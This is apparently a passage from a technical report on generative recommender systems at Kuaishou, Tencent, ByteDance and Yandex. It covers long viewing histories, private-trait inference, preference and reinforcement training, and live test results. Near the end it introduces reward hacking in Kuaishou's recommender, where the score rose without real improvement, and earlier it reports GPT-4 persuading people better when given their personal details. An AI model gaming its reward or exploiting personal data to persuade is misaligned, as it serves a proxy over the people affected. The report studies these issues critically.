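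The improvement is largest for heavy users. When Si and colleagues divided Kuaishou's users into three groups by history length, accuracy rose most for those with the longest histories. Highly active users are only 2% of the total but account for 60% of the time spent in the app. At Pinterest, Xia and colleagues used two years of user data to set the maximum history length, and gave more weight to frequent visitors because they contribute more engagement and revenue.

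Predictive accuracy therefore improves most for people who already spend the most time on these services. The companies' tests do not show how many of these people would like to stop sooner.

A long history can also widen what people see. A model given only the last hour of a user's activity may keep recommending the same subject, whereas one given the last three years can return to an interest the user has neglected. TWIN V2 increased the diversity of recommendations by 0.74% in one part of Kuaishou and 0.26% in another, but by only 0.005% in the third. Pinterest also reports more diverse recommendations. These results count slightly in favour of long histories, although a system can use a wider range of interests to keep people watching as well as to please them.

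### What a viewing history reveals

A viewing log records when a person is awake, and a month of videos about debt or a particular illness suggests something about her life. A recommender can learn such traits without labels. If people who are short of money watch different videos from other people, training will tend to preserve that difference in the model's summary of each user because it helps predict the next view. None of these companies' papers reports testing which traits the summaries contain.

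Researchers have predicted private traits from other digital records, such as Facebook Likes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied about 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Likes and answered questionnaires. A simple statistical model separated Black from white users with an AUC of 0.95, gay from straight men with 0.88 and Democrats from Republicans with 0.85. It predicted drug use much less well, with an AUC of 0.65. The model seldom relied on obvious clues, since fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages.

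Digital records predict income, personality and depression less accurately. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues used Likes and posts from 2,623 Americans to make predictions that correlated with income at up to 0.43. For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues logged the phones of 624 volunteers for 30 days. App use, music listening, and daytime and nighttime activity predicted several personality traits, with correlations of roughly 0.4. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues identified depressed patients with an AUC of 0.69, but they used the text of posts by 683 patients, which a viewing log does not contain.

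An AUC can make such inferences sound more certain than they are. Suppose 5% of users are depressed, and a model correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it flags 40 who are depressed and 190 who are not, so more than four in five flags are wrong. An employer or insurer who acted on them would treat many people unfairly. A recommender can tolerate such errors because a mistaken guess leads to one skipped video, and the skip helps correct the guess.

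The average user in Kuaishou's TWIN V2 dataset had 14,500 recorded views, while the average volunteer in the Facebook study had 170 Likes. But a view is a less deliberate signal than a Like, because it depends partly on what the recommender showed the user.

Compression also removes some information about when a user watches, because OneRec averages the times of the videos in each long-term cluster. If a user watches bicycle repair videos before breakfast and at midnight, the average may be a time when she never opens the app. The 128 vectors therefore probably describe her lasting interests better than her daily routine. The inputs for recent and strongly liked videos keep exact times, so late-night viewing could still influence what the model recommends next.

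### Does knowing a person help to persuade her?

Experiments with political messages mostly find that using personal information adds little to their persuasiveness, though much criticism of targeting stems from the fear that a system that knows someone well can find an argument they can't resist.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 personal details about participants and had it write messages for them. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of single messages, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization added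 less than one percentage point on average, while training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect.

The evidence is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. The 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it does not directly measure how much the personal facts contributed.

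The experiment closest to recommendation involved choosing among existing messages. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how various messages affected different kinds of people, then used the results to decide who should see which one. In one study, this worked at least 70% better on average than the alternatives, including showing everybody the best single message. The advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues, and matching on more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain, so more data about each person does not automatically make targeting more persuasive.

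### Why choosing a video may be different

A video's effect on a viewer can be divided into its general appeal and its fit with that viewer. If a message already appeals to people in general, tailoring can improve only the fit, which seems to matter little when every message must argue for the same policy. Knowing who is watching helps much more in a feed, because a feed can also change the subject. A clip about bicycle chains may hold one person for five minutes and bore most others at once.

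Prediction also helps more when there are more options. In the simple model introduced earlier, if predictions correlate at 0.3 with how well an option fits, choosing among 5 messages gains about 0.35 standard deviations, while choosing among 10,000 videos gains about 1.16, more than three times as much. Accounting for the greater spread among videos would widen the difference further.

A recommender also learns from repeated attempts. Participants in the experiments saw one message or had one conversation, whereas the average Kuaishou user in the TWIN V2 data produced 134 recorded actions a day. The system can use each action to check its last prediction, then recommend something else within seconds.

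Because of these differences, the persuasion experiments do not establish that long histories are harmless. The differences do not show that feeds change minds either, since the recommenders predict views and purchases, and a person can watch a whole video without believing it. The more plausible risk concerns how often someone encounters a subject. If a man is trying to stop gambling, a feed with three years of his viewing history can show him existing gambling videos on the evenings when he is most likely to watch, even if arguments written for him would be no more likely to convince him.

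## Generating a whole session: the first OneRec of 2025

Kuaishou answers each request with a batch of short videos, usually 5 to 10, which the user swipes through in order. It calls this batch a session, though other companies call it a slate. A model that scores each video separately can't account for the videos before and after it. In February 2025, Deng and colleagues described the first version of OneRec, which generates the whole session as one sequence. They further trained it to favour sessions that a reward model scored highly.

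### Why the five best videos may not make the best list

Suppose the woman who watches bicycle-repair videos would enjoy any one of five clips about chains. Each scores highly by itself, but once she has watched two, the other three are worth much less to her. Cascades handle this with rules. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, lists several, including quotas for each type of content, removal of duplicates and limits on how often the same thing is shown. It argues that a system built from such rules can produce only a small fraction of the possible lists.

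Order matters too, because people can leave after any video. Yan and Li (2025), in *ReAlign*, value a list as follows:

value of a list = Σₜ P(the user reaches position t) × value of the item at position t

The chance that a user reaches a position is the product of the chances of continuing past every earlier one. In an invented example, a user watches video A for 60 seconds on average and video B for 70, but leaves after A 10% of the time and after B 40% of the time. Showing A first gives 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 123 seconds. Showing B first gives 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 106 seconds. A system that sorts videos by their individual expected watch times would start with B and lose 17 seconds.

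A model trained on whole lists can learn to put A first because fewer people leave after it, whatever they think of it. That order may suit the user, but list generation could also increase the pressure to keep watching, even if no single prediction becomes more accurate.

The number of possible lists rules out checking them all. Filling five ordered places from 1,000 candidates allows

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴

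lists, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that scored a billion lists a second would need more than 11 days for one request. A generative model builds one list piece by piece instead, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

### How OneRec generates a session

Kuaishou's engineers first selected good sessions from the logs. Their criteria included watching at least five of the videos, passing a threshold for total viewing time, and liking, saving or sharing something. All of these measure engagement. If a user found what she wanted in the first video and closed the app, her session would fail the first criterion.

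The model takes in the last 256 videos that the user watched properly or responded to, each as a three-token semantic ID. The engineers forced every cluster in a codebook to hold the same number of videos, because ordinary quantization crowds too many under some codes. In the published experiments a session had five videos, so the model generates 15 tokens, plus a marker before each video:

P(session | history) = product over all 15 tokens of P(token | history, all earlier tokens)

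The tokens the model generates for the third video depend on the first two videos. If good sessions in the logs usually switch to another subject after two clips about bicycle chains, the model can learn to do the same without a hand-written rule.

The decoder, which generates tokens, is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, which holds a large share of the parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer in OneRec has 24 of these networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the two with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. The deployed model has about a billion parameters but activates only 13% of them when serving, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests.

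### Making pairs of better and worse lists

The model described so far only imitates good past sessions. To improve on them, Deng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

Chatbot developers can easily collect such pairs by generating two answers to one question and asking a person which is better. A feed provides no such pairs, because each request produces one list and the log records only how the user responded to it. The user's next list is a poor substitute for a second list from the same request, because by then the user has watched several more videos and may want something else.

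Kuaishou's engineers filled the gap with a reward model trained on logged behaviour. It represents each video in relation to the user's history, and a self-attention layer then adjusts each representation to account for the other videos in the session. Four output networks use the combined result to predict the session's watch time and the chances that the user will view, follow and like.

For each user selected for preference training, the current version of OneRec generates 128 sessions by beam search, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring session becomes the chosen one of the pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The rejected session is useful because OneRec gave it a fairly high probability, so it is a mistake the model might make, whereas a random list would be too easy to reject.

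Deng and colleagues do not explain how they combine the four predictions into the score used to pick the winning session. Different weights for watch time and likes could change which session wins, just as they could change a ranking in the old cascade.

### From the KL-regularized objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same aim as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let x be a user's history, y a list and r(x, y) its reward. Let π be the policy and π_ref the reference policy. Training should make this quantity as large as possible:

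average of r(x, y) over lists drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same lists. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The DPO loss follows in four steps.

1. Define a new policy, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with high-reward lists made more likely.
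2. Solve that definition for the reward: r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Assume that list w beats list l with probability σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The subtraction removes Z(x), which would have required a sum over every possible list.
4. Put the policy in training in place of π* and minimize the negative logarithm of that probability:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

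*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this loss for language models. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, but the reference policy still imposes it implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen list and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the two terms is then log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. But the loss depends only on this difference, so it would be just as low if the chosen list became half as likely and the rejected list one-eighth as likely. OneRec has some protection against this because it continues next-token training on real sessions at the same time.

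*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) extends the method, under the name S-DPO, to one chosen item and many rejected ones. Write s(y) for β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Using the formula as *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) restates it, the loss simplifies to

L_S-DPO = −log ( exp s(w) / [exp s(w) + Σₗ exp s(l)] )

The fraction is the probability of picking the chosen item out of the whole set, and with one rejected item the formula becomes ordinary DPO. S-DPO takes its rejected items from those the user has no recorded interaction with. This avoids using a reward model, but the user may have liked some of the rejected items.

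OneRec repeats the procedure in rounds. The model from each round generates the preference pairs for the next round and serves as the reference policy there. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in one round, but not how far it drifts over many. In the ideal case, where every round reaches its optimum for the same reward r, k rounds multiply a list's original probability by exp(k × r/β), apart from the normalizing constant. This is equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In practice, the next-token training pulls the model back towards real sessions.

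### What the tests found

Deng and colleagues compared three versions with Kuaishou's cascade, using 1% of the traffic on the app's main page.

| Version | Total watch time | Average time per view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion, with preference training | +1.68% | +6.56% |

The abstract gives the final model's gain in watch time as 1.6%. Preference training accounts for 0.47 percentage points of it, less than the 0.64 points from making the model ten times as large. A model that only imitated successful sessions already achieved most of the improvement over the cascade.

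Time per view rose about four times as much as total watch time. If both measures cover the same views, people watched about 4.6% fewer videos and spent longer on each. As with the gains from generating more candidates, this doesn't necessarily mean the videos were better.

The offline results look far more impressive, but they were scored by the same reward model that chose the training pairs. Preference training raised the predicted watch-time score by 3% for the average session and 26% for the best one, and the predicted chance of a like by 10% and 82%. (The paper's text gives the best-session gains as 4.04% and 5.43%, which are differences in percentage points.) A policy trained towards a model's scores should do well on those scores, so only the live test can show whether users liked the recommendations more.

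The live results apparently matched the reward model's predictions less closely for likes, where it had predicted its largest gains. Deng and colleagues concede that the live results showed limitations in interactions such as likes, but they give no figures.

Among the other training methods compared, ordinary DPO raised the average watch-time score by 2% but lowered the like score by about as much, while S-DPO raised the watch-time score by 3% and left likes almost unchanged. OneRec's method did slightly better than S-DPO on watch time. These differences in the average are all smaller than the spread reported around each number, and OneRec's method is clearly ahead only on the best session.

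The engineers applied preference training (DPO) to a random 1% of training samples, which achieved about 95% of the best performance they observed. Raising the share to 5% required five times as much GPU capacity to generate the sessions and improved performance little. A company that already has a generative recommender and a reward model can therefore use the reward model to adjust the recommender with fairly little extra compute.

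### Tencent's slates

Generating a list one token at a time is slow, and beam search makes it slower because the system has to track many partial lists through all 15 steps. *HiGR* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tencent split the job in two. A 14-layer planner first produces an embedding for each place in the list, which roughly describes what should go there. A two-layer generator then turns each embedding into a semantic ID. The planner makes a single pass, and the system uses beam search only for the three tokens of each item.

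When Tencent tested this without caching intermediate results, it was more than five times as fast as OneRec-style decoding. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) extends the idea by decoding each item while the planner moves on to the next position.

HiGR also gets its training pairs in a different way. Its chosen list consists of videos that the user engaged with, sorted by how well she responded. The engineers then spoil that list in three ways:

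- They shuffle it, to teach the model about order.
- They replace some items with ones that received negative feedback, to teach it what the user actually wants.
- They keep the first item and fill the remaining places with the items most similar to it, to teach it to avoid repetition.

The method doesn't need a reward model to predict which list is better, but it still assumes that engagement shows what people want. Its loss, ORPO, compares the odds of the two lists, p/(1 − p), and adds an ordinary imitation term for the chosen list. ORPO has no reference policy, so the imitation term is the main thing that keeps the model close to past behaviour.

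In offline tests, the repetitive lists helped make HiGR's recommendations more varied without reducing accuracy. Before preference training, HiGR scored 0.52 on a measure of how much the items in a list differ from one another, while Tencent's own version of OneRec scored 0.48. Training with all three kinds of spoiled list raised HiGR's score to 0.62 and improved the ranking of videos that users received well.

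In a live test on 5% of traffic, Pang and colleagues found that watch time rose by 1.22%, video views by 1.73% and requests for new lists by 1.57%. Unlike in OneRec's results, views grew faster than watch time, so people spent slightly less time on each video. *TGR* (2026), a later report from Tencent, adds results from two more services, where watch time rose by 1.14% on one and advertising revenue rose by 0.56% on the other.

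ByteDance has since applied list generation to shopping while keeping the earlier stages of its cascade. *OneTrans-GSR* fills each page from candidates that an existing ranker has already scored. Its reward model scores complete pages and runs only during training, so it can be larger than a model that has to run for each request. Sales per user rose by 2.63% and repeat purchases by 2.03%. The system also blocks forbidden choices at every step of generation, which restores some of the control engineers had between the stages of a cascade.

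### Kuaishou's return to single videos

Kuaishou soon stopped generating whole sessions. The *OneRec Technical Report* of June 2025 describes "a point-wise generation paradigm", in which the decoder generates only the three tokens of a single video. Its description of the decoder doesn't explain the change. *TGR* classifies both versions as generating items individually, but in the February model each video depended on the ones before it.

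Less computation is a likely reason, since a single video needs 3 tokens and a session of five needs 15. Training may also have become simpler, because with a separate reward for each video, engineers no longer have to work out which of five videos kept the user watching. By June, Kuaishou had also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, which compares many generated videos for the same user instead of comparing the best session with the worst.

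One drawback of this change is that a reward for a single video ignores what the user does during the next four, so the model cannot learn from it that video A should come before video B. The reward also doesn't discourage repetition, such as a third clip about bicycle chains, so a later step has to remove the repeats.

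## Reward models and reinforcement learning in Kuaishou's production OneRec

Kuaishou's June 2025 version of OneRec first learned by imitation from about 100 billion records of videos that users had seen. This is less than a week of data, since the company collects 18 billion such records a day. The old cascade had chosen almost all of these videos. To go beyond its choices, the engineers had OneRec propose videos that the cascade might never have shown, and trained it further on a reward model's scores for them.

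### A preference score made of behaviour

The reward model's output is the P-Score, short for preference score. As the *OneRec Technical Report* explains, the network takes in a user and a video and has a separate branch for each of several responses, including clicks, views, long views and likes. Each branch learns to predict one response. The last layers combine the branches' results with information about the user and the video, and output a single number p between 0 and 1. The engineers train p against all the recorded responses at once by minimizing

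loss = Σₖ wₖ × [−yₖ log p − (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the user gave response k and 0 if she didn't, and wₖ is a weight that the engineers adjust.

Kuaishou's engineers wanted to replace the cascade's weighted sum, which was hard to tune and used the same weights for everybody. Their loss leads back to something very similar. Suppose the true chance of response k, for this user and this video, is qₖ. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero puts its minimum at

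p = Σₖ wₖqₖ / Σₖ wₖ

This is a weighted average of the predicted chances. With illustrative weights of 1 for a click, 2 for a long view and 5 for a like, a clip with chances of 60%, 30% and 4% scores (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 8 = 0.175. A network that fitted the data perfectly would use the same weights for every user, so a clip's score would differ between users only because the predictions did. Real networks fit imperfectly, so the trained P-Score may differ from this average. Either way, people at Kuaishou still decide how much a like counts relative to a long view.

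"Preference" in this system means predicted behaviour. The responses the engineers name are all actions users take in the app, not answers to questions about what they wanted.

### Training on 512 candidates

After the imitation phase, OneRec trains continuously on live data in two ways at once. In one, which is still supervised, engineers discard the half of sessions with the shortest play time and train the model to predict the videos in the other half. This filter favours longer viewing even without the reward model. If play times followed a bell curve, the retained sessions would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean.

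The other is reinforcement learning, which uses a random 1% of the users in the retained data. A separate service generates 512 videos for each of these users, and the reward model gives every video a P-Score. The service receives new parameters once every 1,000 training steps, so the videos come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

Kuaishou's method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each sampled output's reward with the average of its group. The result of the comparison for video i is its advantage:

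Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If a group of four videos has rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.187. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last video more probable and the first two less probable, while the third has no effect.

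Advantages depend only on how the videos' rewards compare within a group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07, which predict that the user will ignore nearly every video, give the same four advantages as rewards of 0.400, 0.401, 0.402 and 0.405, whose differences may be only noise in the reward model. Whenever the rewards differ, at least one video gets a positive advantage, which pushes its probability up. Since a group contains only videos, the policy cannot learn that a user would rather stop watching.

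Kuaishou calls its variant Early Clipped GRPO, or ECPO. Training maximizes the average, over users and the videos in their groups, of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ )

where

ρᵢ = π(oᵢ|u) / max( π_old(oᵢ|u), π(oᵢ|u) / (1 + ε + δ) )

Here, oᵢ is the video, u is the user, π is the current policy, and π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the video. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Training treats the denominator as a constant. The engineers set δ to 0.1, and the numbers below are based on an assumed ε of 0.2.

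For the video with an advantage of 1.60, ρᵢ begins at 1 and grows as the video becomes more probable. Once the video is 20% more probable than when the service generated it, the expression stops rising, so training stops raising the video's probability. For the video with an advantage of −1.07, training stops lowering the probability once it has fallen by 20%. Ordinary GRPO has both limits too.

However, ordinary GRPO does not limit the ratio when a video with a negative advantage has since become more probable, perhaps because the supervised training favoured it. If its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10, and a few such videos can destabilize the whole model. ECPO raises the denominator to 0.01 / 1.3, or about 0.0077, which reduces the ratio to 1.3. The update still lowers the video's probability, but it is 7.7 times weaker.

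These limits apply only within each batch of generated videos. Because Kuaishou dropped the KL penalty, it relies on the supervised training to keep the model stable over many batches.

### Where the gain came from

The one-week test ran on 5% of traffic across Kuaishou's main app and Kuaishou Lite. One group of users saw the policy's outputs directly, while another saw only those the reward model selected.

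| Change from the existing system | Policy alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| App Stay Time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time, Kuaishou | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Watch time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% |

With selection, seven-day lifetime (a measure of how well the app retains users over a week) rose by 0.05% in the main app and 0.08% in Lite. Kuaishou considers a 0.01% increase significant.

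With the policy alone, users spent about as long in the app as they did with the cascade, but liked, followed and commented less. Almost all of the gain in App Stay Time came from having the reward model select from the policy's outputs, a step that closely resembles the final ranking stage of a cascade. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning with the P-Score raised App Stay Time by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in Lite over the same model without it. Selection added 0.53 and 1.18 percentage points, about two and five times as much.

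A likely reason is that selection uses the reward model directly on every request, while training has to pass the reward model's knowledge to the policy through 1% of users and many small updates. Selection also improves with more candidates. In offline tests, the P-Score of OneRec's recommendations rose from 0.08 with 8 candidates to 0.34 with 512, which Kuaishou chose for production. In experiments with a simpler reward, reinforcement learning added less as the number of candidates grew, so the two methods partly substitute for each other.

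An appendix to the same report explains that the headline figures compare OneRec's fresh recommendations with stale ones. At busy times, Kuaishou answers some requests with cached videos left over from an earlier request instead of running its cascade, and OneRec took over requests of this kind. For a stricter comparison, the engineers ran the cascade afresh for every request in another group, with 1% of traffic. Against that group, OneRec's gain in App Stay Time fell to 0.20% in the main app and 0.55% in Lite, and its gain in seven-day lifetime fell to 0.03% and 0.02%. In Lite, likes were 1.71% lower than with the fresh cascade.

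Kuaishou could therefore have had more than half of the reported gain in App Stay Time by running its old cascade without the cache. By subtraction, the uncached cascade appears to have beaten the cached one by about 0.34% and 0.69%. If so, the policy alone was worse than the uncached cascade, since its gains over the cached one were 0.01% and 0.06%.

At the evening peak, Kuaishou used to serve users cached recommendations, chosen before their last few swipes, because fresh results were too expensive. OneRec's running costs were 10.6% of the old pipeline's, and the same request now triggers a new search that takes those swipes into account. This is a fairly concrete example of optimization pressure on users rising because computation became cheaper, whether or not the new model was better than the old one.

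By mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the two apps' main feeds. It also handled all requests in Kuaishou's local services business, where the value of sales had risen by 21% and the number of orders by 18% in experiments.

### A cheaper decoder

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) changes both the model and the source of its rewards. In the first version, an encoder processed the user's history and a decoder generated the video's three tokens. For a history of about 512 positions, 97.66% of the computation went into processing the history and 2.34% into generating the recommendation.

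OneRec-V2 has no encoder. A small module converts each entry in the history into a vector once, and every layer of the decoder attends to these same vectors. Only a start marker and the first two tokens of the video's code, from which the model predicts the third, pass through all the layers. For a model with a billion parameters, this design cut computation by about 94% and left the prediction loss almost unchanged, at 3.27 against 3.28. Giving each of the 18 layers its own vectors for the history, as ordinary transformers do, brought no improvement.

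The engineers used some of the savings to train models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the amount of training data fixed, the loss followed

loss = 3.13 + 3,660 / N^0.489

where N is the number of parameters. According to this curve, the largest model was already within about 0.05 of the floor of 3.13, and doubling its size again would lower the loss by only about 0.015. More data could lower the floor itself. The model that Kuaishou tested on users had 1 billion parameters, but it processed about 3,000 positions of history instead of 512.

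### Rewards from real viewing

Once OneRec served a quarter of the traffic, Kuaishou could observe how people responded to its recommendations and began using those responses as rewards. This requires no extra videos or scoring, so training is no longer limited to 1% of users. The responses also contain none of the reward model's mistakes for the policy to exploit.

Play time is the most plentiful response, but long videos collect more of it merely by being long. The engineers correct for this in three steps:

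1. They sort the videos in a user's history into groups by length, with each group covering a wider range than the one before. If the ranges double, one group holds videos of 32 to 63 seconds and a later one holds videos of 512 to 1,023 seconds.
2. They calculate how the user's play time for a new video ranks among her play times for past videos in the same group.
3. They give the top quarter of videos in each training batch an advantage of +1. A video that a user has marked as disliked gets −1, and all the others get 0.

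Suppose the woman who follows bicycle repair plays 50 seconds of a one-minute clip. If that is at least as long as she played 34 of the 40 past clips in its group, the clip scores 0.85. She also plays 50 seconds of a ten-minute video. That is at least as long as she played only 3 of the 30 past videos in its group, so the video scores 0.10. The two would score the same on raw play time. If the cutoff for the top quarter is 0.75, the clip gets +1 and the ten-minute video gets 0.

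This removes a reason to recommend long videos for their length, and comparing each user only with herself keeps heavy viewers from dominating the rewards. The target is still viewing time. A video counts against the policy only if the user explicitly objects to it, so one that she swipes away at once gets the same advantage as one that she watches for an ordinary time.

Dislikes needed special treatment because their gradients can become very large. Nobody knows the probability with which the old cascade chose a video, so the engineers use OneRec's current probability π instead. The ratio of the current probability to the original one is then always 1, and clipping never limits the update. But the gradient that suppresses a disliked token is proportional to 1/π, which is 1,000 for a token with a probability of 0.001. For the cascade's videos, Kuaishou's new method, Gradient-Bounded Policy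 Optimization, replaces this factor with 1 / max(π, 1 − π), which never exceeds 2. This weakens the gradient most for improbable tokens, which need little suppression anyway.

Training worked better when it included users' responses to OneRec's own recommendations. When the engineers used only responses to the cascade's recommendations, App Stay Time in the main app rose by 0.165% over the first OneRec, but people viewed 0.9% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments. When they added responses to OneRec's, App Stay Time rose by 0.227%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%.

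### How the reward changed what users did

Another experiment compared the two kinds of reward in otherwise similar versions of OneRec-V2. These are the changes in the main app relative to the first OneRec:

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

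Rewarding the P-Score, which includes responses such as likes, produced many more interactions. The feedback reward, based mostly on play time, did slightly better on App Stay Time. Users did more of what Kuaishou rewarded, but the choice of reward made little difference to how long they stayed.

The differences in interactions are probably less precise than they look. The feedback version raised comments by 0.9% here, but a version with the same settings raised them by 6.4% in the test of OneRec's own recommendations. Results for comments can apparently vary by five percentage points or more between tests, so only the larger gaps in the table deserve much confidence.

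For the main test, the engineers used feedback alone to keep the system simple. Over a week on 5% of traffic, App Stay Time rose by 0.467% in Kuaishou and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite compared with the first OneRec. Seven-day lifetime rose by 0.069% and 0.034%, respectively. The engineers acknowledge that their reward uses a fixed rule to link short-term viewing to long-term value, rather than optimizing long-term value directly.

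The engineers also report a test in which OneRec-V2 answered every request for a separate group with 1% of traffic. Comments rose by 29% in the main app and 17% in Lite, and App Stay Time rose by 0.405% and 0.958%, respectively. But views of videos new to the platform fell by 44.7% and 36.7%, and cluster density, which presumably measures how closely recommendations resemble one another, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The engineers describe both of these last two trends as concerning.

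The fall in views of new videos is surprising because semantic IDs are supposed to help with those videos. But the feedback reward reinforces only videos that people have already seen, and few people have seen a new one. The old pipeline may also have had rules that guaranteed new uploads some exposure. The fall is the clearest sign in Kuaishou's results that letting one optimized model choose the whole feed can narrow it. Creators would notice first, because their new videos would find no audience even while the engagement figures still looked excellent.

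### Yandex's Sona: selection without reinforcement learning

Like OneRec, Yandex's music model Sona uses a learned score to choose from its own output, but it uses no reinforcement learning. The *Sona Technical Report* says that the developers add a training stage only after a controlled comparison has shown that it helps, and that they don't yet have such evidence for reinforcement learning.

The part of Sona that generates tracks learns only from tracks that listeners responded to well. Yandex trained a larger model, the Teacher Ranker, on a year of listening to score likes above plays, plays above skips, and skips above dislikes. During training, Sona proposes tracks, the teacher scores them, and a small ranking module inside Sona learns to reproduce the scores. When a listener asks for music, Sona generates up to 1,024 codes, and the module ranks the tracks they represent because the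 teacher is too slow to use at that stage.

*Gryphon-v2* compares this kind of teacher to a reward model. Unlike OneRec's reward model, though, the teacher affects which tracks are generated only indirectly, through the part of the network that reads the listener's history, which generation and ranking share.

Yandex's preliminary tests are consistent with Kuaishou's finding about selection. The same model generated candidates for two groups of listeners, and only the ranking differed. Listening time rose by 1.62% over the cascade when Sona's own module ranked the candidates, and by 4.32% when the teacher did. The teacher also used histories four times as long, so the extra gain reflects more information as well as a stronger model.

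In another test, the engineers changed only the weight on predicted likes in the teacher's ranking. Likes did not change significantly with no weight, rose 6.56% with a moderate weight, and rose 11.93% with twice that weight. Listening time rose 2.05% to 2.45% in all three groups. As at Kuaishou, a company could increase a particular response considerably without much effect on how long people stayed.

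For the seven-day test on smart speakers, Yandex extended Sona's input history to 8,192 events and gave the system to 15% of users. Listening time rose by 6.30%, and voice commands to repeat a track rose by 17.99%. The repeat commands are somewhat better evidence than listening time that people enjoyed the music, since a speaker can keep playing when its owner isn't paying attention.

Russian news reports disagreed about what was new in Sona. Naked Science's *«Яндекс» представил Sona* calls it the first model in the world able to replace a whole cascade. In *Яндекс представил ИИ-модель Sona*, a news report of 1 October 2026, Yandex claims only that Sona is its first model to do the whole job without hand-picked features. Kommersant's claim is between these two: it describes Sona as the first successful replacement of a cascade by a system without such features. Naked Science's claim is hard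 to defend, since OneRec was already serving all of Kuaishou's local services in 2025, and Yandex's own engineers cite earlier single-model recommenders.

When the engineers published their results in August 2026, they had not yet given Sona to all users and wanted to run a test lasting several months first. They found that Sona drew on less of the catalogue than the cascade did, but saw no decline in how much it explored new content. They thought this might be because Sona learns from logs that the existing system produced. If so, exploration may decline after a full launch, because Sona updates itself from new listening data, typically within 45 minutes, and most of that data would then be responses to its own choices.

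## Reward hacking in recommenders at Kuaishou and JD.com

Before Kuaishou's engineers settled on the P-Score, they looked for good reinforcement-learning settings using a simpler reward, predicted view-through, which is the chance that a user will view a given video. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes live tests of a recommender optimizing this single number. It reports reward hacking in one test, meaning a rise in the reward score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure.

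### Fewer videos, watched for longer

In the scaling tests described earlier, generating more candidates led people to watch fewer videos for longer. Reinforcement learning pushed a narrow search in the same direction. All changes are relative to Kuaishou's old system:

| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | App Stay Time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
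| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
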